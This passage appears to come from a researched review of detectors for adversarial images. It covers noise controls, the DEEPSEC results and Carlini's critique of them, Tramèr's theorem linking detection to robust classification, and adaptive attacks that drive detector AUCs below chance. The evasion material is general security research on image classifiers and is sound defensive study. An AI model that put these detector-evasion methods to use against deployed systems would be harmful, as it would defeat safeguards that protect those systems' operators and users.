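2. For a new image, ask the classifier for a label and rebuild the image as a member of that class.
3. Measure the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.
4. Compare this error with those of the clean training images, and flag the image if the error is unusually large.

If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the autoencoder reconstructs the cat as a dog, so the error is large. Random noise usually leaves the label at "cat", so the reconstruction stays close to the image.

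On MNIST, Kalaria and colleagues compared their detector with three other methods that rebuild images. Two of these, PuVAE and Defense-GAN, were designed mainly to remove perturbations, so the researchers adapted them for detection. Each AUC in the table measures how well a method separates adversarial or noisy images from clean ones, so a value near 50% is best for noise.

| Method | Random noise | FGSM, L-infinity limit | FGSM, L2 limit | PGD |
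|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 61% | 98% | 84% | 98% |
| PuVAE | 72% | 96% | 60% | 95% |
| Defense-GAN | 52% | 77% | 60% | 65% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 52% | 99% | 95% | 97% |

PuVAE separated clean images from noisy ones better than from images perturbed by the L2-limited attack. The conditional autoencoder barely separated noisy images from clean ones on either dataset, with an AUC of 51.4% on CIFAR-10. But it was worse at detecting attacks on CIFAR-10, with AUCs of 91% for FGSM, 78% for PGD and 75% for DeepFool.

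The noise was about as long as the L2-limited FGSM perturbations. Its L2 length was roughly 1.6 on MNIST, where the attack's limit was 1.5, and roughly 1.0 on CIFAR-10, where the limit was 1. At these nearly equal lengths, the autoencoder responded much more strongly to the attack than to noise on MNIST, with AUCs of 95% and 52%. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, with AUCs of 63% and 51.4%. The noise isn't a matched control for FGSM with an L-infinity limit, because it was about 38% as long as those perturbations on MNIST and 58% as long on CIFAR-10.

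### When noise changes the label

A detector that looks for a mismatch between image and label will probably also flag noisy images that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers disagree about whether to count these as false alarms.

*Feature-Filter* (2021) tests a detector on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise, but leaves out those where the noise changes the classifier's prediction. By the paper's more lenient criterion, the detector correctly accepted close to 95% of the photographs with Poisson noise.

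*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, 2020) treats noise that fools the classifier as an attack. Its detector projects an image's activations onto several random subspaces and checks whether the nearest class is the same in each. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUC was 93.0% for images misclassified because of noise and 96.4% for PGD examples. On a subset of ImageNet, the AUC was higher for noise (87.1%) than for PGD (76.0%).

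*AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) trains its detector on images misclassified because of random noise instead of on adversarial examples. The detector measures how strongly the predicted class's score depends on the activations in one layer. This dependence was far greater for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, whether an attack or random noise had caused the error.

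These detectors are useful for rejecting unreliable answers, but their alarms are weak evidence that someone has tampered with an image. A test for tampering should include every noisy image and report separate false positive rates for those that keep their label and those that don't.

### Detectors that look at pixels

Pixel-based detectors are more likely to confuse noise with an attack because they don't check how the perturbation affects the classifier. *PixelDefend* (2017) used a model that estimates how probable an image's pixels are, given the training images. The model was highly sensitive to many kinds of small perturbation, mainly those that made the image less probable. Kalaria and colleagues list this method as unable to tell random noise from attacks.

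Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, trained one network to estimate the perturbation from the altered image alone and another to classify the estimate as adversarial or not. On CIFAR-10, a version trained on Carlini–Wagner examples made to fool one classifier detected those made to fool others with almost 100% accuracy. Its accuracy on PGD examples was 50%, no better than chance, apparently because it had learned the texture of Carlini–Wagner perturbations.

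The researchers tested their detector on ordinary ImageNet photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turned a random 10–60% of the pixels black or white. Accuracy fell for their detector and for two others, DLA and PACA. The drop was small for their detector and DLA, but PACA, which had matched their detector on clean images, became unstable.

This noise is far stronger than a typical attack. Turning a tenth of the pixels in a mid-grey 224 by 224 photograph black or white gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 61, five times the maximum possible under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The test shows how the detectors perform on badly damaged images, but not whether they can tell an attack from noise of the same size.

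*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. On one test photograph, FGSM raised this measure to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%. But smooth perturbations are easy to distinguish from these attacks, which Corbino notes produce nearly random patterns of plus and minus signs. Truly random signs would probably also raise the measure.

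*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) gives more direct evidence of this problem. Its detector caught FGSM, BIM and PGD examples better than Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool examples. The researchers attribute this to CLIP's sensitivity to noise, because the first three attacks produce perturbations that resemble noise, while the other two produce perturbations that follow the edges in the picture. Such a detector would probably flag noisy photographs too.

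### Recent tests with noisy images

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) contains the most informative recent test. It describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, and reports false positive rates at thresholds set on clean images. The test includes only noisy images that keep their original prediction.

| False positive rate on clean images | With noise up to 4/255 | With noise up to 8/255 | With noise up to 32/255 |
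|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 22.2% |

Noise up to 8/255, a common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, had almost no effect on the false positive rate. Stronger noise multiplied it by 12 at the strictest threshold, the one a rarely attacked system would need.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 99% and an accuracy of 96.4% for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-C, a collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The researchers conclude that their detector doesn't mistake noise for an attack. This follows if the AUC measures how well the detector separates adversarial images from noisy ones, but the results table doesn't show which two groups were compared. If they were noisy and clean images, an AUC of 99% would mean that noise triggers the detector.

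Other recent tests found many false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to identify attacks by the instability of several deepfake detectors' outputs. In a control experiment on 20 real images, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 produced a pattern that closely resembled that of suspected attacks, with a similarity of 0.89 out of 1. The similarity fell to 0.68 when the standard deviation was raised to 0.05. In a larger test, low-quality JPEGs of real images almost always triggered false alarms, and the researchers switched to a different signal.

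Noise can also enter after the image is captured. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) studies networks split between two machines, one of which sends its activations to the other. Transmission noise caused the detectors to flag many harmless inputs as attacks. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) suggests that training the detector to recognise unintentional noise as a separate class could address such errors.

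It is hard to say how often researchers still omit noisy controls. In their 2021 survey of ten earlier detectors, Kalaria and colleagues list seven as not tested on random noise. These include the detector from Feinman and colleagues, who did test it on noise, so the correct number is at most six. The ten papers aren't a random sample, and there seems to be no similar count for detectors published since 2025. Ford and colleagues recommended in 2019 that researchers consider testing new defences on standard collections of corrupted images. Some now do, but the noise in those collections has preset strengths, so it may not be the same size as the attack.

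## Do visibility and noise tolerance predict which adversarial examples are detected?

Neither measure predicts detection consistently, because detectors respond to different properties of an adversarial example. In *DEEPSEC*, PGD examples had a high perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) and the highest possible noise tolerance estimation (NTE). One detector separated them perfectly from ordinary images, while another rated them less suspicious than ordinary images.

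### What the three detectors measure

Ling and colleagues tested feature squeezing, MagNet and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector from Ma and colleagues, which looks for activations outside the region that ordinary images occupy.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image and scores it by how much the classifier's output changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) measures this change as an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. When several kinds of squeezing are used, the score is the largest distance.

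Suppose squeezing changes the toy network's probabilities for the ordinary cat photograph from 86.7% cat, 11.7% dog and 1.6% ship to 80%, 18% and 2%, a distance of 0.13. The attacked photograph, which lies just past the boundary, might go from 58.4% dog and 39.2% cat to 30% dog and 68% cat, a distance of 0.58. An example deep in the wrong class might stay at 99.99% dog, so its distance is almost zero. The attacked photograph near the boundary would then score higher than the ordinary one, and the deep example would score lower.

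MagNet rebuilds each input with an autoencoder trained on ordinary images. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) describes its two tests. The first measures the reconstruction error, which large perturbations should increase. The second measures how much the classifier's probabilities for the input and the rebuilt image diverge. If the classifier is very confident that both belong to the same class, the probabilities hardly diverge, so the second test can miss the same deep examples as feature squeezing.

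### PGD and DeepFool in DEEPSEC

The table sets *DEEPSEC*'s measurements of two attacks on CIFAR-10 beside the detectors' AUCs.

| Attack | PSD | NTE | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 166 | 1.000 | 100% | 16.5% | 59.2% |
| DeepFool | 2.7 | 0.058 | 64.0% | 86.3% | 81.0% |

Neither PSD nor NTE predicts detectability in general, because the three detectors do not rank the attacks in the same order. LID has a higher AUC for PGD than for DeepFool, while feature squeezing and MagNet have higher AUCs for DeepFool.

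The worked example would lead us to expect PGD's low AUC under feature squeezing. With an NTE of 1.000, the wrong class has almost all the probability, and squeezing may barely change that. In DeepFool's examples, the wrong class leads only narrowly, so squeezing can easily change the predicted class.

Reversing the feature-squeezing score would give an AUC of 83.5% for PGD, nearly as high as the 86.3% for DeepFool. The score therefore separates both attacks from ordinary images almost equally well, but DeepFool examples tend to score higher than ordinary images and PGD examples lower. A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low scores, but it would have to divide its false positives between the two. With a 5% false positive rate split evenly, it could flag only the 2.5% of ordinary images with the highest scores and the 2.5% with the lowest.

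The two attacks differ in perturbation size, confidence and algorithm all at once, so this comparison can't show which of these matters.

The PSD for PGD also looks low. Every weight in a PSD based on magnitudes is at least 2, so a PSD of 166 means the changes add up to at most 83, or 0.027 per value on average. The L-infinity limit was 0.1, so either PGD used only about a quarter of that limit on average, or the code calculated PSD differently. The difference between 166 and 2.7 is still large enough to show which attack made the larger changes.

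### FGSM at rising strength

Ling and colleagues also ran FGSM at several L-infinity limits, up to 0.6. As the limit rose, one detector's AUC fell from 100% to 6.6%. In *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019), a GitHub discussion that Carlini started, the platform's maintainer said the test showed no clear relationship between perturbation size and detection AUC.

The 6.6% means that an ordinary image scored as more suspicious than an adversarial one in 93.4% of pairs, so the score separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order. Averaging the two extremes gives 53.3%, which suggests a detector close to guessing, although its score separated the groups well at both extremes.

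Size therefore very strongly affected this detector's score. If the AUC fell gradually, it must have passed through 50% at some intermediate strength, where flagging either high or low scores would have worked poorly. Bhusal and colleagues found a similar reversal when they strengthened PGD against a noise-based test.

Ling and colleagues are still right that larger perturbations aren't always easier to detect. A detector with a fixed rule and an AUC of 6.6% would miss nearly all attacks at a low false positive rate.

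Other results in the same test went the opposite way. In an unfinished draft of his critique, Carlini notes that MNIST examples with a limit of 0.2 were harder to detect than those with a limit of 0.5. He attributes this to FGSM, which takes a single step. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 could make a smaller change, but FGSM always moves every value by the full amount. The test therefore shows how detectors respond to larger FGSM steps, not how well an attacker could do with a higher limit.

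### Carlini's objections

Carlini's main objection is that Ling and colleagues tested the defences with attacks computed against an undefended classifier. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), another GitHub discussion, he compares this to building a computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but only because nobody had adapted the malware.

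The maintainer replied that the paper states this assumption, and that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best one. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should state the assumption too. He reported that a speaker at a security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full access.

He also found that the attacks were weaker than they should have been. The table shows success rates on MNIST. The L-infinity limit was 0.3 for every attack except JSMA, which limits the share of pixels it changes.

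| Attack | Success rate in *DEEPSEC* | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, on the same network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | Official implementation |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

*DEEPSEC*'s version of one defence, adversarial training with PGD, also had faults. It used a smaller network than the original method requires, trained it for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, and mixed in clean images. Carlini suggests these faults may be why a weaker form of adversarial training performed better.

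Small differences between attacks are hard to interpret because the error ranges are missing. Carlini measured a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points for FGSM. With that much variation, two single runs of the same attack could easily differ by 15 points, and about one pair in twenty would differ by more than 19.

Some of the perturbation limits were large enough to let an attacker erase the image's content. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and at 0.6 the attacker can produce a faint version of a different picture. If the object has disappeared, the classifier's original answer is no longer correct. The maintainer defended 0.1 for CIFAR-10 by saying that Goodfellow and colleagues had used it, and described the larger values as a simple comparison. Carlini twice asked for a justification of values such as 0.6, but the discussion ends without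 one.

Carlini's last major objection is to averaging results over attacks. An attacker can choose the attack that works best. A defence that always stops nine attacks and never stops a tenth has an average success rate of 90%, but it does not protect against an attacker who uses the tenth. *DEEPSEC* also averaged over attacks limited in different norms (about half in L-infinity, 45% in L2 and 5% in L0), in proportions that no attacker would use.

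The draft also objects that Ling and colleagues adjusted the detectors' thresholds separately for each attack, though a defender has to choose a threshold before knowing which attack will come. Even after this adjustment, the false positive rates ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so the detection rates weren't comparable.

### What the detector results can still show

Carlini recommends disregarding the tables of defence and detection results except as evidence about whether attacks on one model transfer to another. The detection results do have a limited use, because a detector leaves the classifier unchanged, and an attacker who doesn't know about the detector can be expected to attack the classifier as if it were undefended. The AUCs measure how well the detectors work against that kind of attacker only.

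The faulty code makes it unsafe to treat the rows as typical results for PGD or DeepFool. It matters less for the relationship between the measures and detection, provided that both were measured on the same images. Even a badly implemented attack produces images whose perturbation size and confidence can be compared with their detector scores. The AUCs don't depend on a threshold, so the objection about adjusted thresholds doesn't apply to them.

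Variation between runs is unlikely to explain large differences in detection rates, such as 100% and 16.5% for the same attack under two detectors. Rankings based on average detection rates are much less reliable. The paper's conclusion that all the detectors perform comparably is also much less reliable, and it obscures how much their results differ on individual attacks.

### Do attacks that look alike have similar detection rates?

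*On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2024) examines whether researchers could test a defence on a few representative attacks. This would be safe if attacks that alter images in similar ways also had similar success and detection rates.

The researchers applied 12 attacks, in 222 configurations, to the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two networks, ConvNet12 and the larger ResNet-50. For each altered image, they computed 12 measures of its difference from the original. Four were Lp norms, and most of the others came from research on image quality. They then ran MagNet and feature squeezing with false positive rates of about 2%.

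The table gives results for nine of the attacks. The elastic-net attack resembles Carlini–Wagner but also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the classifier's labels, not its gradients.

| Attack | Success rate | Detected by MagNet | Detected by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| BIM | 88% | 63.0% | 65% |
| PGD | 100% | 99% | 100% |
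| DeepFool | 97% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Elastic net | 100% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| JSMA | 96% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 21.2% | 6.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 99% | 23.0% | 12.0% |

Puccetti and colleagues grouped the images by the 12 measures, and the FGSM, BIM and PGD images tended to fall into the same groups. But MagNet detected 5.7% of the FGSM images, 63% of the BIM images and 99% of the PGD images. On ConvNet12, the elastic-net images fell into the same groups as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump images, but feature squeezing detected the HopSkipJump images about five times as often as the elastic-net images.

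In a more direct test, the researchers trained a model to predict from the 12 measures whether a detector would catch an image. They trained it on one attack and tested it on another. They scored its predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The coefficients average 0.12 on ConvNet12 and 0.18 on ResNet-50, excluding PGD, which the detectors almost always caught.

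The best result on ConvNet12 was for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which work in similar ways. Training on the first and testing on the second gave a coefficient of 0.70, and the reverse gave 0.64. On ResNet-50, the same pair gave only 0.23 and 0.41. For FGSM and BIM, training on one attack and testing on the other worked fairly well on ResNet-50, with coefficients of 0.50 and 0.60, but gave only 0.004 and 0.12 on ConvNet12. A relationship found on one classifier may therefore not hold on another.

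Puccetti and colleagues conclude that almost any reduction in the set of attacks could undermine the evaluation of a defence. Their results seem to justify this, but they are weaker evidence that the measures contain no information about detection. The detection rates for DeepFool and FGSM were barely above the false positive rate, so a model had little to predict. The tests also required predictions to carry over from one attack to another, and a model trained on a mixture of attacks might have done better. The 12 measures did not include PSD or NTE.

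The published limits for PGD run from 0.01 to 10, although pixel values have a range of only about 1, so the largest limits would let the attack replace the picture entirely. The published numbers of configurations also add up to 279, not 222.

The results for PGD also contradict *DEEPSEC*. A detector that catches every PGD example at a false positive rate of 2% must have an AUC of at least 98%, but *DEEPSEC* reports an AUC of 16.5% for feature squeezing. The studies use different classifiers, different attack settings and possibly different kinds of squeezing, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

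Few researchers seem to have tested such links since. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) reports a related test on text, where attackers change words instead of pixels. It compares how well several methods find the altered words with how accurately they detect attacks. The two were strongly correlated on news articles (AG News) and business reviews (Yelp), but not significantly correlated on film reviews (IMDB). Finding a perturbation is different from measuring its visibility, but here too the relationship held on only some datasets.

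### Attack type

Detection can depend more on the attack algorithm than on whether the attack succeeds. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a simple detector that uses only the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. High frequencies correspond to fine detail. The detector learns from examples of each attack which frequencies reveal that attack.

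The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 for attacks on a wide residual network. AutoAttack combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD. The false positive rates follow from the published scores, assuming equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images.

| Attack | Success rate without a detector | Adversarial images flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 100% | 4.7% |
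| BIM | 99.4% | 100% | 9.3% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 100% | 10.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 57.3% | 56.0% |

The detector caught every example from the first four attacks but did hardly better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, although those two attacks succeeded just as often. A version that also examined the classifier's internal activations missed 47.0% of the DeepFool examples and 40.7% of the Carlini–Wagner ones. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack's usual limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because it makes the examples easy to detect.

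Feature squeezing tends to have the opposite strengths. According to Roth and colleagues, its designers reported that it detected 100% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 but only 55% of PGD examples, both with fewer than 5% false positives. The designers suspected that squeezing works better against small perturbations.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) found the same pattern for feature squeezing in a comparison covering four recognition tasks. Feature squeezing did well on Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net examples, but its detection rate was as low as 33% on other attacks. MagNet did better on FGSM and PGD than on Carlini–Wagner and the elastic net. In *DEEPSEC*, by contrast, MagNet had a higher AUC for DeepFool than for PGD, so even the same detector doesn't always do better on the same kind of attack.

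### Perturbation size

Lorenz and colleagues also tested their frequency detector on ImageNet photographs at different resolutions. It missed 11.0% of AutoAttack examples at 32 pixels per side, 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74 at 32 pixels per side and 6.96 at 128, so the same L-infinity limit allows a much larger total change at higher resolution. The detector missed about half of the DeepFool examples at every resolution.

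A fixed threshold can also catch perturbations of one size more often than another. *HAWKEYE* (2019) tested feature squeezing with a threshold that caught 91% of strong attacks at a false positive rate of 3.8%. The same threshold caught only 58% of attacks whose perturbations were one-sixteenth as large. Lowering it to catch 90% of the weaker attacks raised the false positive rate to 17.9%. Larger perturbations were easier to detect here, unlike in the comparison between PGD and DeepFool.

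### Confidence setting

The Carlini–Wagner attack's confidence setting κ also affects the detection rate. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, LID detected at least 72% of the examples from each of six attacks at their standard settings. When the researchers raised κ from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate for Carlini–Wagner fell below 2% on all four classifiers.

NTE does not help predict whether LID will detect an adversarial example. A logit lead of 50 gives an NTE of 1.000, the same as PGD's in *DEEPSEC*, where LID had an AUC of 100%. So LID can catch almost all or almost none of the examples with the highest possible NTE, depending on the attack and the experiment.

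Training on more varied examples may not solve the problem. Lu and colleagues found that LID performed poorly even when they trained it on adversarial examples with a range of confidence levels.

At least one detector catches high-confidence adversarial examples as reliably as low-confidence ones. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* proposes this detector, which relies on trapdoors, weaknesses that the defender builds into the classifier to attract attacks. Its detection rate stayed between 97% and 100% as the confidence parameter κ rose from 0 to 100, and was 100% when κ was above 80.

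### Counting only successful examples

NTE includes only examples that fool the classifier, but some detection studies also include failed attacks. *Feature Squeezing* includes them in its plots and notes that its detector separates successful examples from ordinary images even more clearly. Puccetti and colleagues also recorded the detectors' outputs for failed attacks, which made up 30% of FGSM's attempts but none of PGD's. Detection rates may therefore differ between attacks partly because some attacks fail more often.

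Leaving out failures creates a different problem, because each attack then has its own set of images. In *DEEPSEC*, a single-step attack aimed at the least likely class succeeded on only 134 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while its iterative version succeeded on all 1,000. Carlini points out that this makes later results for the two attacks incomparable. The 134 images may have been unusually close to a decision boundary, which could affect their NTE and detection rate.

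Lorenz and colleagues multiply an attack's success rate by the share of examples that the detector misses. On small photographs of celebrities' faces, PGD fooled the classifier 90.9% of the time and the frequency detector missed 30.7% of the examples, so 27.9% of all attempts fooled the classifier and went undetected. This calculation is exact only if the miss rate is measured only on examples that fooled the classifier.

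## What do the measures show when the attacker knows them?

An attacker who knows how researchers score adversarial examples can build examples that score well. The attack from Luo and colleagues, for example, maximises the probability gap used in noise tolerance estimation (NTE) while keeping the perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) under a limit, so it is designed to score well on both measures.

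A measure that separates existing attacks from ordinary images describes only the examples those attacks produce. In *DEEPSEC*, NTE was 1.000 for PGD and 0.058 for DeepFool. The toy network's ordinary cat photograph has a gap of 0.75 between its two most probable classes, so a detector that accepts only gaps near 0.75 would catch both attacks. But an attacker who knows this rule can aim for a gap of 0.75 too. In the toy network, this takes a perturbation of length 2.88, twice the adversarial distance, so the rule forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation but doesn't prevent the attack.

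### Testing against informed attackers

Detectors, including noise-based ones, that did well against fixed attacks later failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. So a noise-based detector can hide its fresh random draws, but researchers should assume that the attacker knows the distribution they come from.

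Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough to test a defence, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues call success against such attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. This is sound advice for security claims, though tests with fixed attacks still show which existing attacks a detector catches.

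Some attackers know only part of the defence. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences against attackers who had some or all of the training data and could usually query the defence, but couldn't see inside it. They measured how much each defence raised the share of adversarial examples that a network handled correctly. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences raised it by less than 25 percentage points against every attack, as did seven on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

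The noise-based detector from Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions on CIFAR-10. It gained 31.9 points in one test and averaged 19.3 across attackers with different amounts of training data. On Fashion-MNIST, its average gain was only 2.3 points. The other, which rejects an image unless several networks agree on its label, gained up to 66.7 points but lost 17 points of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Detectors can therefore help against partly informed attackers, but the benefit varies between datasets, and they may greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

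### Tramèr's theorem

Detection claims are hard to verify by experiment because a better attack might succeed where earlier ones failed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) provides a check that doesn't require a new attack. A detector that is robust at distance ε can be used to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier has to name the right class and can't reject any input.

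The theorem has three premises:

1. Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. This is true of all the Lp norms used here.
2. The detector accepts the ordinary image and labels it correctly.
3. The detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of the ordinary one.

The new classifier runs the detector on its input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

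Suppose an attacker has altered a cat photograph by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, the label is right by the third premise. If the detector rejects it, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is one and is within ε/2. Even if the search finds a different image first, that image is within ε/2 of the altered photograph and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector also labels it "cat" by the third premise.

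Suppose, for example, that each image is a single number and an ordinary image of a cat is 5. The detector labels inputs from 4.2 to 5.6 "cat" and inputs above 7.4 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust for this image at ε = 2, because it either labels each input from 3 to 7 "cat" or rejects it.

An attacker moves the cat from 5 to 6, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 5 to 7. In that range, the detector accepts only inputs between 5 and 5.6, which are all labeled "cat", so the classifier returns "cat".

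If the attacker moves the cat by 1.5, to 6.5, the search runs from 5.5 to 7.5. That range now includes both inputs labelled "cat" and inputs labelled "dog", so the answer depends on which the search finds first. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because 1.5 is more than half of ε.

Suppose the detector had also accepted 6.8 as a dog. The search from 6 could then have found 6.8 and returned the wrong label. But 6.8 is 1.8 from the original cat, so the detector would not have been robust at distance 2. Every error by the classifier corresponds to an error by the detector in this way, so if the detector is robust on 90% of ordinary images at ε, the classifier is robust on at least 90% at ε/2.

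The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct about half as many.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most papers reported error rates separately, so he estimated that each detector's robust accuracy was at least 100% minus the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary images. He compared this estimate with the best robust accuracy known for a classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier better than any then known.

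The table shows five detectors already discussed and one from Miller and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Images | Attack limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε, at least | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
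| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The detector from Roth and colleagues is one of the two whose claims were not implausibly strong. The 66% is too low to come from their best-known result, in which the detector caught 99.1% of PGD examples with 0.2% false alarms and a classification error of 3.8%. For that result, the formula gives 95.1%, far above the best classifier's 79%. The 66% fits their test with informed attackers, in which detection fell to 71–81%.

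A claim that passes this check can still be wrong. Mahmood and colleagues cite a later study that found flaws in this detector when the attacker had full access.

Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, which explains many of the implausible claims. But testing an informed attacker doesn't help if the attack is weak. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested an informed attacker on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 4.0. Their detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of 20%, and the classification error was 5%, so the formula gives a robust accuracy of 56% at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier at that distance reached 10%. On MNIST, they allowed perturbations of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually replace one digit with another.

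### How far the theorem reaches

The search may be impossible to carry out. At an ε of 8/255, it covers every image within 4/255 of the input. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can then take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient-based search might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and a fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast classifier is robust.

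Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers would still be surprising. The construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no extra training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images, but accuracy on attacked test images is much lower. This evidence covers only known methods and doesn't rule out that unlimited computation at the time of use could help.

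Later theory takes limits on computation into account. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved that defending by detection and defending by giving correct answers are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where many answers can be correct, they used cryptographic assumptions to construct a case in which detection is impossible but a defense can still give correct answers.

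Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that every learnable classification task has an attack, a defence, or both, that works against every opponent with less than roughly the square root of its own computing resources. Defenders with that little computation also flag the attack's inputs about as often as ordinary ones. An attack or defence that uses a trillion units of computation, for example, would work against opponents with fewer than about a million. The proof doesn't establish which of the two exists for photographs. It also allows attackers to submit any input at all, so Tramèr's theorem doesn't apply to it.

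The theorem also requires a true distance. The size of an adversarial patch, counted in adjacent pixels, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. PSD isn't symmetric, because its weights come from the starting image. Adding texture to a clear sky gives a high PSD, but removing the same texture gives a lower one, because the textured sky has a larger local deviation. The proof therefore doesn't cover attackers who face a PSD limit instead of an Lp limit.

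Finally, the third premise covers every image within ε, not just those that known attacks produce. A detector that catches 99% of examples from uninformed attackers doesn't meet this premise, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem becomes relevant only when someone presents the 99% as robustness against all attacks. It also can't be applied to papers that report only an AUC, because an AUC doesn't give the false positive rate and miss rate at any one threshold.

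### Recent tests with informed attackers

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked five detectors on three image collections, using an attack designed for each detector. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives AUCs at an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| What the detector uses | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
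|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 2.7% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| All logits combined ("energy") | 1.9% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Distance from typical activations | 0.6% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| A small classifier trained on activations | 3.0% | 8.3% | 37.0% |
| A second network trained against informed attackers | 79.1% | 80.8% | 79.9% |

The first four detectors all have AUCs below 50%. Reversing their scores wouldn't help for long, because an informed attacker would adapt to the reversed rule too.

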